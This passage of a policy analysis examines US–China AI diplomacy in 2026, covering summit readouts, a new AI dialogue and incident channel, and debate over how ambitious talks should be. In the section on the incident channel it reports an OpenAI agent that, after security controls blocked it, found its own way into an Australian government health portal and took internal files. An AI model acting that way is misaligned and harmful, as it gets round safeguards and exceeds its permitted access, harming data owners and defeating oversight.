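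Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing the following month. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said they had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had not formally announced one by then, so Geopolitechs pieced together the American position from television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but found it hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

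Hegseth was on the trip, so the Pentagon was at least represented in Beijing. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Hegseth: US and China Agreed to Keep Talking About AI Guardrails* that in Singapore at the end of May he called talks about guardrails productive, but added that "it's also our job to run the fastest". None of these American remarks concerned autonomous weapons.

On 12 June, within a month of the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable but limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. The order covered foreigners in general, so it did not break any promise to China. Still, Chinese officials could see that Washington's first response to a dangerous model was to keep it from other countries.

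### The September agreement, line by line

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the meeting as economic and trade talks and mentioned AI in one sentence. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency".

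Xi began a state visit to the United States three days later, and afterwards each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. The table also uses China's separate readout of the Xi–Trump meeting, which Lonergan quotes.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
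| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |
| Misuse | Not in the passage on AI | In the separate readout: the two countries can jointly prevent it |
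| Human control | Not in the passage on AI | In the separate readout: "AI must be kept under human control" |

The passages in the two lists are so similar that negotiators probably agreed on most of the wording. The main exception is the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. This could matter if one government later argued that an old targeting program was not super intelligence and that its failures did not have to be reported.

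China's commitment to human control appears only in the separate readout. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not list it among the eight results, so China did not present it there as a formal agreement between the two countries.

After listing the eight results, Xinhua reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". China therefore seems to treat military crises and AI incidents as separate matters. Officials who work mainly on finance and trade negotiated the AI channel, and Allen's point that the Foreign Ministry cannot speak for the PLA applies at least as strongly to them.

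### What the incident channel would have to handle

Berkowitz immediately pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Two cases in the CCTV News (央视新闻) report show why these details matter.

The first case comes from CNN, which reported in September that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo. American forces believed the ship was carrying nuclear material and were preparing to board it on the high seas when an officer checked the intelligence report and found that AI had helped write it. Washington could have kept quiet about the mistake even if the ship had been Chinese, because nobody had boarded it. But if American forces had boarded a Chinese ship, their officers would have had to explain themselves to the Chinese navy very quickly, and a line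 between economic officials would be a slow way to do it.

The other case involved an AI agent built by the American company OpenAI. In June, security controls blocked the agent while it was collecting Australian medical data. It then found its own way into a government health institute's data portal and took internal files. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told Australia on 10 September. A government cannot promptly warn another about an incident that the responsible company has not noticed or reported.

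Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when something goes badly wrong with one of its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such alerts would probably cover an agent that broke into a foreign government's system. It is less clear whether they would cover the case of the ship, where the danger came from how the military used an ordinary chatbot. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

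The channel may not be working yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who chairs the Asia Society, said in remarks broadcast by CCTV that he understood the channel was already running. But on 10 November Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Neither government appears to have announced a first message or a test.

### Shenzhen and Bessent's account

In that November speech in New York, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices next, both for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the same article.

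Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's Chinese-language readout lists four other Chinese participants, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Cai Qi, one of the Party's most senior leaders. It does not list a defence official.

In the English version of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese version has the same sentence, and it alone reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Both versions say the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Neither mentions military AI, the incident channel or a session of the new dialogue.

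Bessent went much further on CNBC the next day, describing an understanding about major military actions. He called it one of the trip's major achievements, according to Reuters.

As of early December, Beijing did not appear to have confirmed or denied this account. Neither government has released a text, so public information about the understanding comes from the US treasury secretary.

The account is plausible because Chinese diplomats have said for years that weapons must be under human control, and Xi would have given up little by agreeing. But Xi may only have repeated the general sentence in the Chinese readouts, and Bessent could have taken it as a promise about military operations. The Lima statement covers much less than the Shenzhen understanding, but it is better documented because both governments published its sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024.

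There is also no public sign that the dialogue session due by November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the summit as the promised exchange. But the two presidents probably did not compare methods for testing AI models there, and neither government appears to have reported a separate meeting of experts.

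### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay modest. They propose regular meetings where technical experts from government agencies share what they know about a few dangers, including cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test models for these dangers before release and how they reduce the dangers afterwards.

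The two sides would not have to trade concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a precaution because it is useful at home. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and China's access to American models off the agenda. They also advise against pressing China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. Red lines could come after the two sides had built some trust.

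This plan's main advantage is that it could survive bad relations, since neither side could accuse the other of breaking a bargain. Bessent's November agenda was similar to this plan. However, the list of dangers does not include autonomous weapons. Experts could spend years discussing whether chatbots help terrorists without learning how the PLA tests a drone, so even successful talks of this kind might do little to reduce military distrust.

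Others want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would like agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines in areas including cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and "autonomous military escalation". MacCarthy and Schonander think both plans are too ambitious for the next phase.

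At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition makes McGuire's goal especially hard to reach. McGuire also wants tighter export controls, though outside the safety talks. Beijing would probably see limits on its AI, combined with less access to chips, as the containment Xiao describes.

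Triolo's idea looks more practical now that the two governments have agreed on an incident channel, because they need to define which incidents to report through it. A list of incidents that each side must report would not restrict either country's AI, so even people who think broader red lines are premature could see it as a reasonable next step.

Sceptics can argue that the two governments keep announcing talks without showing that they have held them. Some American arguments for dialogue also give China a reason to be wary. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, she says that without them the United States would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.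 This argument may persuade Americans who oppose the talks, but it is unlikely to encourage Chinese officials to discuss weaknesses openly. Even if the talks have achieved little, the published texts do not suggest that the United States gave up anything to get them.

### Wording, channels and conduct

The wording has broadened since 2024, but there is now less evidence that both governments accept it. The Lima statement covered one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Xi's sentence in Shenzhen covers all AI, and Bessent's account covers major military actions, but neither is in a joint text. The action plan the two governments promised in Shenzhen could fix this. If it includes a sentence on military decisions, Beijing will have confirmed at least part of Bessent's account.

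Channels have improved more, at least on paper. At the start of 2026, the two governments had no official dialogue on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the September results as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Leaving AI to economic officials may help, because China has often suspended military contacts during disputes, while Bessent and He would still have trade to discuss. But a trade dispute could interrupt warnings about AI, and naval officers would still need their own line after a collision at sea.

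There is little sign that either government has changed its conduct. Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected new American curbs on AI chips to test the détente. Bessent praised the military understanding, but in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American labs to stay ahead.

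Chip controls, however, are a poor measure of whether either side fears a surprise attack, and the idea for the incident channel had been on paper for only two months at the start of December. Neither government is known to have changed how it tests or deploys military AI because of the talks. A warning sent through the new channel about a failure the sender could have hidden would be better evidence of trust.
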